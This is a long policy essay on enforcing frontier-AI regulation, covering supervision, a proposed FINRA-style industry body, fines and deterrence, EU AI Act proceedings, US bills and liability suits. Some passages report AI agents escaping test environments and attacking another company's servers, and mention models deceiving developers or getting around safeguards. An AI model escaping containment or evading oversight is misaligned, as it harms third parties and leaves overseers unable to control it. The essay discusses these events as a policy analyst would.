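Other safeguards also failed. When the bank's model showed too much risk from rising interest rates, managers changed its assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which lowered the reported risk. The Federal Reserve's stress test would not have applied to the bank until 2024, and the main scenario for 2023 assumed falling interest rates. The automatic capital rules did not help because the bank's official capital left out about $15 billion of losses on bonds it had not sold.

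An AI supervisor could make the same mistakes and have less time to correct them. Sixteen months passed between the findings of November 2021 and the collapse. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would grow more than twentyfold over sixteen months. It would therefore make sense for the law to give each serious finding a deadline, by which the supervisor must either issue an order or record why it has not.

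Supervision can still be worthwhile. A 2020 study by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from examiners, with banks of similar size that rank lower in their own districts. It found that the banks that got more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

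### An industry regulator for frontier AI

The United States supervises stockbrokers partly through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by member fees. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the market for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to leave the business.

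Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests federal oversight, money mostly from industry, and a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The plan has these main steps:

1. The body sets benchmarks and updates them regularly. A model that scores above the thresholds counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from and whether or not its weights are public.
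2. Developers voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests cover cybersecurity, biological threats and attempts by a model to deceive people or get around safeguards.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, a model must pass them before its developer can offer it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

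Defining frontier models by capability would catch efficiently trained ones that current laws miss. But despite the comparison with FINRA, Hassabis's plan relies mostly on approval before release. FINRA keeps examining a firm for as long as it trades, whereas the proposed body would do little after release beyond working with developers on critical vulnerabilities. The plan also doesn't clearly cover models that a company uses only internally.

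According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), the idea attracted support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and even from David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block releases, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

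American electricity companies show why Bengio's point matters. They ran a voluntary body for reliability standards from 1968. Congress made such standards compulsory only in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

### From federal oversight to a private body

For a few weeks the Trump administration seemed likely to adopt the plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version under the SEC, Kahn writes, citing Bloomberg. Then in mid-August Meta's Mark Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call to Trump, according to a Politico report summarised in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). By early September the White House was considering either a body like FINRA or a voluntary rating scheme like the one for films.

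In *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, a Korean account of a Wall Street Journal report, 정 (2026) writes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump against the plan. They and Zuckerberg reportedly warned that it would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the administration did not pursue it. In July, Musk had called the proposal a good starting point. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg then helped shape the White House accord.

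Anthropic, Google and OpenAI carried on without the government. They hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The companies have not decided whether it will run tests itself, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also have not said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

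### Capture, antitrust and companies that stay outside

Critics fear that the leading companies would control such a body, though they disagree about the result. Some expect it to be too strict with competitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Others expect it to be too lenient with its own members, and FINRA's record partly supports this view. Its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year it could, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so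 it may not be neutral.

FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm can threaten its budget. If three laboratories funded an AI body equally, each would provide a third of its income, more than twice the share Washington Mutual contributed to its supervisor. A levy set by law that companies could not withhold would reduce this problem. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, the former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026) applies lessons from financial crises and accepts an industry body as part of AI regulation, but not as all of it.

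Antitrust law is another difficulty, because it forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. In the 1988 case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a private association's meeting with new members to vote down a standard that would have allowed plastic pipes. The Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity. Honest safety standards set through a fair procedure would probably survive a challenge, but an agreement among rivals to slow development would be much riskier. A private AI body would also lack the considerable protection that FINRA has because the SEC oversees its rules.

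It would also have no power over companies that stay outside. 李 reports that the first round of assessments will probably not cover Meta or many open-source developers. A member that failed a test could presumably leave and release the model anyway, which a stockbroker cannot do. The SEC has to consider whether FINRA's rules burden competition unnecessarily, so by helping to stop federal oversight, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk may have made it harder to prevent the concentration of influence they warned about.

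### Executives who answer personally

Managers will probably look at a problem more closely if they may go to prison or lose their careers over it, whereas a company can treat penalties as a cost of doing business. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that followed the Enron scandal, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that they know of no material misstatement in its accounts and have assessed its internal controls. Wilfully certifying a false report can bring up to 20 years in prison.

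The evidence on its effects is mixed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated their accounts less after the Act, but more often changed business decisions, such as by cutting research spending, to reach a profit target. The Act introduced many reforms at once, so certification may explain only part of the drop in accounting manipulation. Convictions are also hard to obtain. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the certification rule, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of the company's finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

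The chief executive of an AI company could certify that the company ran every test in its safety framework and disclosed every serious weakness it knew of in its monitoring, but nobody could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe. California's SB 53 forbids false statements by the company but doesn't require an executive to certify that its statements are true.

British banking law also holds individual managers responsible. A parliamentary commission found in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a map of who is responsible for what, and regulators must approve the people in the most senior posts. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent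 it.

TSB's case is the most relevant to technology. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to ensure that the main supplier was ready. Such cases are rare. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's supervisory arm, a large majority of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. The government has since proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden.

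A frontier developer could name one manager each for the security of model weights, dangerous-capability tests, internal use and incidents. The EU's Code of Practice already asks signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk, but it has no equivalent of the British penalty for individuals. Naming managers this way would have identified who at OpenAI had to explain why testing continued after the security alert of 27 June. The standard of reasonable steps would be harder to apply than in banking, because nobody has much experience of what a competent manager does when agents start to cooperate.

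### Licences for engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes placing responsibility lower still, on individual engineers. They would need a licence to build commercial AI products, as doctors do to practise medicine. They would complete standard training, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical rules that the profession writes. An engineer who fell below the minimum standard could face a malpractice claim or lose the licence.

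Sharma cites the early Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools within months to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the disease. Later studies found basic errors and judged none of the tools ready for real patients, but hospitals were already using some of them. A licensed engineer would have had a personal reason to refuse to build a tool in four weeks, and an employer would have struggled to find a willing replacement.

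This argument works best where the profession already knows what good practice is. Engineers have a settled rule that a diagnostic tool should be tested on patients whose data did not train it, but they still disagree about how to show that a frontier model won't deceive its developer. Hundreds of people also contribute to such a model, and a dangerous ability may not result from any one person's mistake. Earlier attempts to license software engineers in the United States had little success. The national body that sets engineering exams dropped the one for software in 2019 because few employers required it and only 81 people had taken it in about six years.

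A licence also has little force if the profession rarely takes it away. In a 2019 paper, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers, whom FINRA registers. About half of those with a record of misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year.

### Expertise and independence at the public testing institutes

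A supervisor needs staff who can challenge a laboratory's researchers, and Britain has made good progress in hiring them. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it publishes many of its results. But it depends on developers' cooperation and can't order them to fix anything. It is also part of a government department, and no statute protects its remit. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and narrowed its work to match.

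The US testing centre is weaker on both counts. In November 2026 an Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), found that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting director since. It has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform.

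Critics told the AP that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. That is possible, but outsiders can't tell whether officials have softened a finding if the centre publishes nothing.

The Federal Reserve is an example of a supervisor with legal protection. Its governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and it does not depend on Congress for its budget. A testing institute could have a director with a fixed term, funding from a compulsory levy on developers, and a legal duty to publish its results, omitting only details that would help an attacker.

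## Investigations, orders and fines

Publishing a finding doesn't oblige a company to act on it. Someone with legal authority has to order the company to change what it does, or fine it heavily enough that breaking the rules is unprofitable.

### How large a fine has to be

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a choice that depends on the likely gain and the likely punishment. If a company gains *G* by breaking a rule and faces a penalty *F* with probability *p*, obeying is the more profitable choice only if

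*p × F > G, which means F > G/p*

If a developer can earn an extra $100 million by skipping safety tests and releasing a model early, and has a 10% chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average.

A 10% chance may not be especially pessimistic. Officials have to notice the breach, open a case, prove it and defend the fine in court. If they have a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the first three steps and an 80% chance at the last, the overall chance, *p*, is 10%. Delay weakens the threat further. A fine five years from now has to be about 1.6 times as large as an immediate one to equally deter a company that earns 10% a year on its money.

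With better detection, a smaller fine can deter just as well. Doubling the chance of punishment to 20% would halve the necessary fine to $500 million, which a court is more likely to accept as proportionate.

### Penalties in the current laws

Maximum fines differ greatly between Europe and the American states. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the European maximum for providers of general-purpose models, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the attorney general's role in California.

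| Law | Maximum fine | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |

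A company with $50 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The European maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $1.5 billion for that company. If the chance of punishment is 10%, a $1 million penalty deters only breaches worth less than $100,000 to the company, while the European maximum deters breaches worth up to $150 million. New York's legislature originally passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor's amendments cut both by 90%.

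The state maximums apply to each violation, so the total also depends on how a court counts violations. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the restaurant chain White Castle broke the state's biometric privacy law every time it scanned an employee's fingerprint without proper consent. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The next year, legislators changed the law so that repeated scans of one person count as one violation. An AI law could avoid this uncertainty by specifying whether a developer that skips a test on three models for a month has committed one violation, three or ninety.

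### Gains that a fine does not reach

A company that pays a fine normally keeps the customers and the lead over rivals that it gained. If a developer valued being first to build a far more capable model at $500 billion and faced a 10% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $5 trillion to deter it. No developer could pay that, so a fine alone would not be enough.

Fines set as a percentage of revenue also have little effect on a laboratory that has investors but no sales. The forum post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* notes that revenue thresholds would exclude Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with more than $3 billion of funding and no revenue. The AI Act would cap the fine for such a company at €15 million.

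In a 2017 paper, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British financial firms whose punishments regulators had announced. The firms' reputational losses on the stock market were nearly nine times the size of the fines when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it had hurt third parties. The same may be true of AI developers, because customers have more reason to leave a company whose chatbot leaks their data than one whose model has attacked a stranger. Fines therefore need to be highest for harm to outsiders.

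### Orders to fix, stop or delete

An order can work where a fine can't, because it changes what the company does without having to outweigh the profit.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there. In April the authority listed the changes it wanted, including a clearer explanation of how OpenAI used personal data, a way for people to object to their data being used in training, and age checks. OpenAI had a strong reason to act quickly because it was losing Italian users every day, and it made enough of the changes for ChatGPT to return on 28 April.

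**Emergency stops.** In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise paid about $2 million in penalties over the accident and its reporting. The suspension did far more damage than the penalties, and General Motors gave up on the taxi business in December 2024 after investing more than $10 billion.

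The department could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit. An American frontier developer has no such permit to lose, so officials need a separate power to stop it. They may hesitate to use that power if hospitals or banks depend on its model. A well-designed order would give these customers a short transition period when the danger comes from other uses.

**Deletion orders.** According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the photo-storage company Everalbum kept photos after users had deactivated their accounts and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required it to delete the photos it had wrongly kept or used and the models and algorithms it had built with them, so the company lost what it had gained from them. Deletion suits cases of misused data better than cases of skipped safety tests, because a model may turn out to be safe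 even if its developer skipped a test. Deleting a model can also destroy evidence, so a regulator investigating an accident should normally order the company to stop running the model and keep a secure copy until investigators and courts have finished with it.

### How an EU case proceeds

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, adds the procedure. A full case would go roughly like this:

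1. **Information request.** The Commission demands documents or answers. A company can be liable for a fine if it refuses or gives misleading information.
2. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. **Request for measures.** The Commission can ask the company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.
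4. **Restriction or withdrawal.** The Commission can require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
5. **Fine.** The Commission sends its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply. It can also see the evidence, though some documents go only to its outside lawyers and experts.
6. **Court review.** The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

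The Commission does not have to complete every step. It could fine a company for withholding documents without ever evaluating its model.

When evaluating a model, the Commission can demand the source code, the weights and at least as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which would prevent the company from watching the tests and preparing its answers.

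In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. For example, it can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Commission's AI Office cannot restrict models and can only impose fines. He seems to be wrong about the legal power, which is in both the Act and the new procedure. But he also argued that a restriction might not matter if the model remained available on the internet, and this is a weakness of restrictions on models with public weights.

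The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time in court. These rules keep slow investigations from expiring but do not push the Commission to finish quickly.

A separate procedure, still in draft, will cover AI systems that the AI Office supervises. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš support the draft's rules on access to evidence and time limits for fines. They also want the parties treated equally on procedural deadlines, and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Such protection matters because a small company that reports its AI supplier may still depend on that supplier.

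### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first cases will probably concern the summer's escapes from test environments. MLex reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

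On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence is probably the AI Act's research exemption. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The attack on another company's servers happened outside a laboratory, but nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to leave one, so the companies could argue that it was not real-world testing.

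The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that officials would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He believes legislators will have to update the Act if the exemption covers models that break out of tests. Uuk argued that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating outside its controlled environment.

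Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument than the one about internal use, because it requires companies to reduce systemic risks from the development of their most advanced models, as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would mean very little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission could also concentrate on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public when it took part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources also thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. A court might still accept the companies' reading, particularly for the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

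The AI Office will have few staff to argue all this. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that fewer than a third of the office's employees worked on safety. The unit that holds the new powers had 36 people when enforcement began in August, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. That is about one person for each company that received an information request.

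### What happened under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and is the best available test of how such fines work. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €7.1 billion in fines by January 2026. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed more than half of that total. The largest fine was €1.2 billion, against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

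These totals make the law look stricter than it has probably been for most companies. The campaign group noyb calculated from official figures that only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. noyb brings many complaints itself, and many cases are too minor to deserve a fine, so this isn't a reliable estimate of *p* for a serious breach. But if *p* were 1.3%, a fine would have to be 77 times the gain to deter the breach.

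Large cases were also slow. The activist Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's data transfers in 2013, ten years before the fine. Ireland had imposed more than €4 billion in fines by the end of 2025 but had collected only about €20 million, mainly because companies were still challenging the rest in court.

Courts reduced or annulled some fines on appeal. In 2020, a German court cut a €9.55 million fine against the telecoms company 1&1 to €900,000, and an Austrian court annulled an €18 million fine against the national postal service. In December 2024, almost 21 months after blocking ChatGPT, the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The block, by contrast, had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month.

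Fines are even harder to collect when the company has no office in Europe. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million in total, and Clearview has largely ignored them. OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose because they have European offices and customers, but a foreign laboratory that only publishes its model weights may have no more to lose than Clearview.

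The GDPR still changed what companies did, at least where regulators were watching. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. This fits Becker's formula, because the maximum fine was the same for every kind of supplier and only the chance of punishment differed.

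For general-purpose models, the AI Act avoids one cause of the GDPR's delays. The Commission handles every case, so companies can't benefit from having their headquarters in a country with an overloaded regulator. But the Commission's own team is small and could become overloaded too.

### Federal powers proposed in the United States

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the federal government issue fines and stop orders. Under the July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer that broke its ordinary duties would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, or about 0.7% of that revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* suggested replacing a similar penalty in an earlier draft with a daily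 penalty of $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue, whichever is greater. For the same developer, that would be $50 million a day, reaching the European maximum of 3% of revenue after 30 days.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has several safeguards:

- A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
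- The order must give its reasons and the conditions for lifting it.
- The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.
- Disobeying costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience is a crime.

Anthropic had none of these protections when the administration forced it to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considers such powers potentially legally questionable and lacking in due process, and wants Congress to replace their use. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still get around this by giving a different reason, such as keeping the technology away from foreign nationals.

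The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, so the Hugging Face breach would probably not have justified a stop order, even though OpenAI clearly needed to change how it ran its tests. The July version offered little between a daily fine and a suspension. Trahan's November revision adds corrective orders, which could require a company to repair a test environment without halting all work on the model.

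Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published their outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors are still collecting comments on the text.

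The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower proposal, has the highest daily penalties. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order would face up to $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum daily penalty equals only about three and a half hours of revenue.

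None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills passed committees during the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who may bring a case

State attorneys general have experience suing large companies, but they also handle matters such as fraud and pollution and may have nobody who can judge a safety evaluation. A central office can hire specialists and treat companies consistently. But if that office is timid or short of staff, nobody else may act. The FRONTIER Act would combine the two approaches. A new Commerce Department official would write the rules and receive the reports, while the US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in could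 seek penalties.

In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the AI systems their developers build on them, while national authorities supervise most other systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). So the AI Office would handle a complaint about ChatGPT, and a national authority would usually handle one about a small firm's hiring tool.

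Legislators can also let private parties sue over a breach, which can lead to earlier enforcement. Illinois passed a biometric privacy law in 2008 that lets individuals sue, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case that users began in 2015. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce. The state did not sue Meta, Facebook's parent company, until 2022, although it then won a larger settlement of $1.4 billion.

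Private enforcement would work less well for most frontier safety duties. People usually know when a company has scanned their fingerprints, but nobody outside a laboratory can see that it skipped a test, and skipping it may not have injured anyone yet. Lawsuits for damages are a separate matter because they require an actual injury. A right to complain may be more useful for breaches without a clear victim. Under the EU procedure, a business that builds on another company's model can report a breach, and if its complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before closing them.

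### One national rule or a federal minimum

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law by barring states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

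Representative Jay Obernolte and the bill's other sponsors want to give developers clear rules and avoid a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). There is a good case for this. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and a company trying to contain an escaped agent shouldn't have to fill in several different forms. Federal officials also have access to classified intelligence about threats. A large state that adopts very strict rules can effectively set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. So far, though, the state rules are fairly similar, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's law.

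Opponents of preemption want a federal minimum that states may exceed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors agree. Jacobs calls their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

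States can also correct each other's mistakes faster than Congress can correct its own. Illinois added outside audits less than a year after California passed a law without them. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, but the FRONTIER Act could prevent the state from adding new reporting duties. The federal rule on reporting might be better than the state ones, though, because Trahan's summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt.

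American mortgage lending suggests that removing state rules before federal ones are ready is risky. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from most state laws against predatory loans. Lei Ding and colleagues later found evidence that this raised the risk of default on those banks' loans in states with strong laws. Car pollution rules offer a compromise. For decades, California has been able to ask the federal government for permission to set stricter emission limits, which other states may then copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, but the arrangement depends on continued federal support, and Congress revoked several of California's permissions in 2025.

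The June draft would have ended preemption after three years, which would at least have forced Congress to revisit rules for a fast-moving technology. A federal minimum seems safer while nobody knows how well a federal regulator would enforce its own law. Congress could deal with much of the duplication separately by creating a single incident form that every state must accept but can add to.

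## Suing for harm, insurance and compensation

Fines normally go to the state, so someone harmed by an AI system usually has to sue to get compensation. The claim may be for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or for a defective product, which often doesn't require proof of carelessness. Either way, the claimant has to connect a particular company's conduct or product to their loss, and AI makes nearly every step of this difficult.

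### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim requires a duty of care. A hospital plainly owes one to a patient whose scan it reads with AI, but the company that trained the underlying model may not know that the hospital exists. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice, said in a 2026 statement that a developer is unlikely to owe a duty for uses of a general-purpose model that it could not foresee. The firm that built the scanning tool might owe one if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for a radiologist to spot. If the developer's contract excludes liability, that firm could have to compensate the patient and recover nothing from the developer.

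The claimant must then show that the defendant fell below the required standard. Common practice is relevant but not decisive. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932 in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, although most tugs had none. The radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals also skip a particular test. But the claimant has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, usually without having seen how the model was built.

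Causation is often the hardest part. A model may give different answers to the same question, and its developer may have retired it or deleted the logs. The British taskforce suggests simulations that compare different safeguards. Suppose that a replay produces the harmful answer in 60 of 100 runs without a safeguard and in 10 of 100 with it. The chance that the safeguard would have prevented the harmful answer is about

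*(60 − 10) ÷ 60 = 83%*

This would meet a court's "more likely than not" test. If the safeguard only reduced the figure to 40 runs, the chance would be 33% and the claim would normally fail, even though the company had left out a useful precaution.

A user's own acts may also break the causal link between the AI and the harm. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as breaking that link, with exceptions such as a death the defendant could have foreseen. In other cases a jury can divide the blame. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that in August 2025 an American jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash, the first such verdict against a maker of self-driving technology. The jury assigned 67% of the blame to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, and 33% to Tesla.

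Finally, the loss must be of a kind the law recognises. Courts compensate injuries and damaged property much more readily than purely financial losses. If an AI agent disables a payment network, shops may lose a day's sales without any damage to their property, and many courts would refuse them compensation in a negligence claim.

### The American chatbot cases

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs it, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed:

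- **Product.** She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations.
- **Free speech.** The company argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that they were speech at all, though she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.
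- **Suppliers.** Google could be liable as the maker of a component, if Garcia proved her account of its role.

These were preliminary rulings, and other judges don't have to follow them. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed the rulings.

Character Technologies did not ask Conway to dismiss the case under Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for content other people provide. The law probably does not cover chatbots, because they compose their own answers. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a hearing in 2023, but his remark has no legal force.

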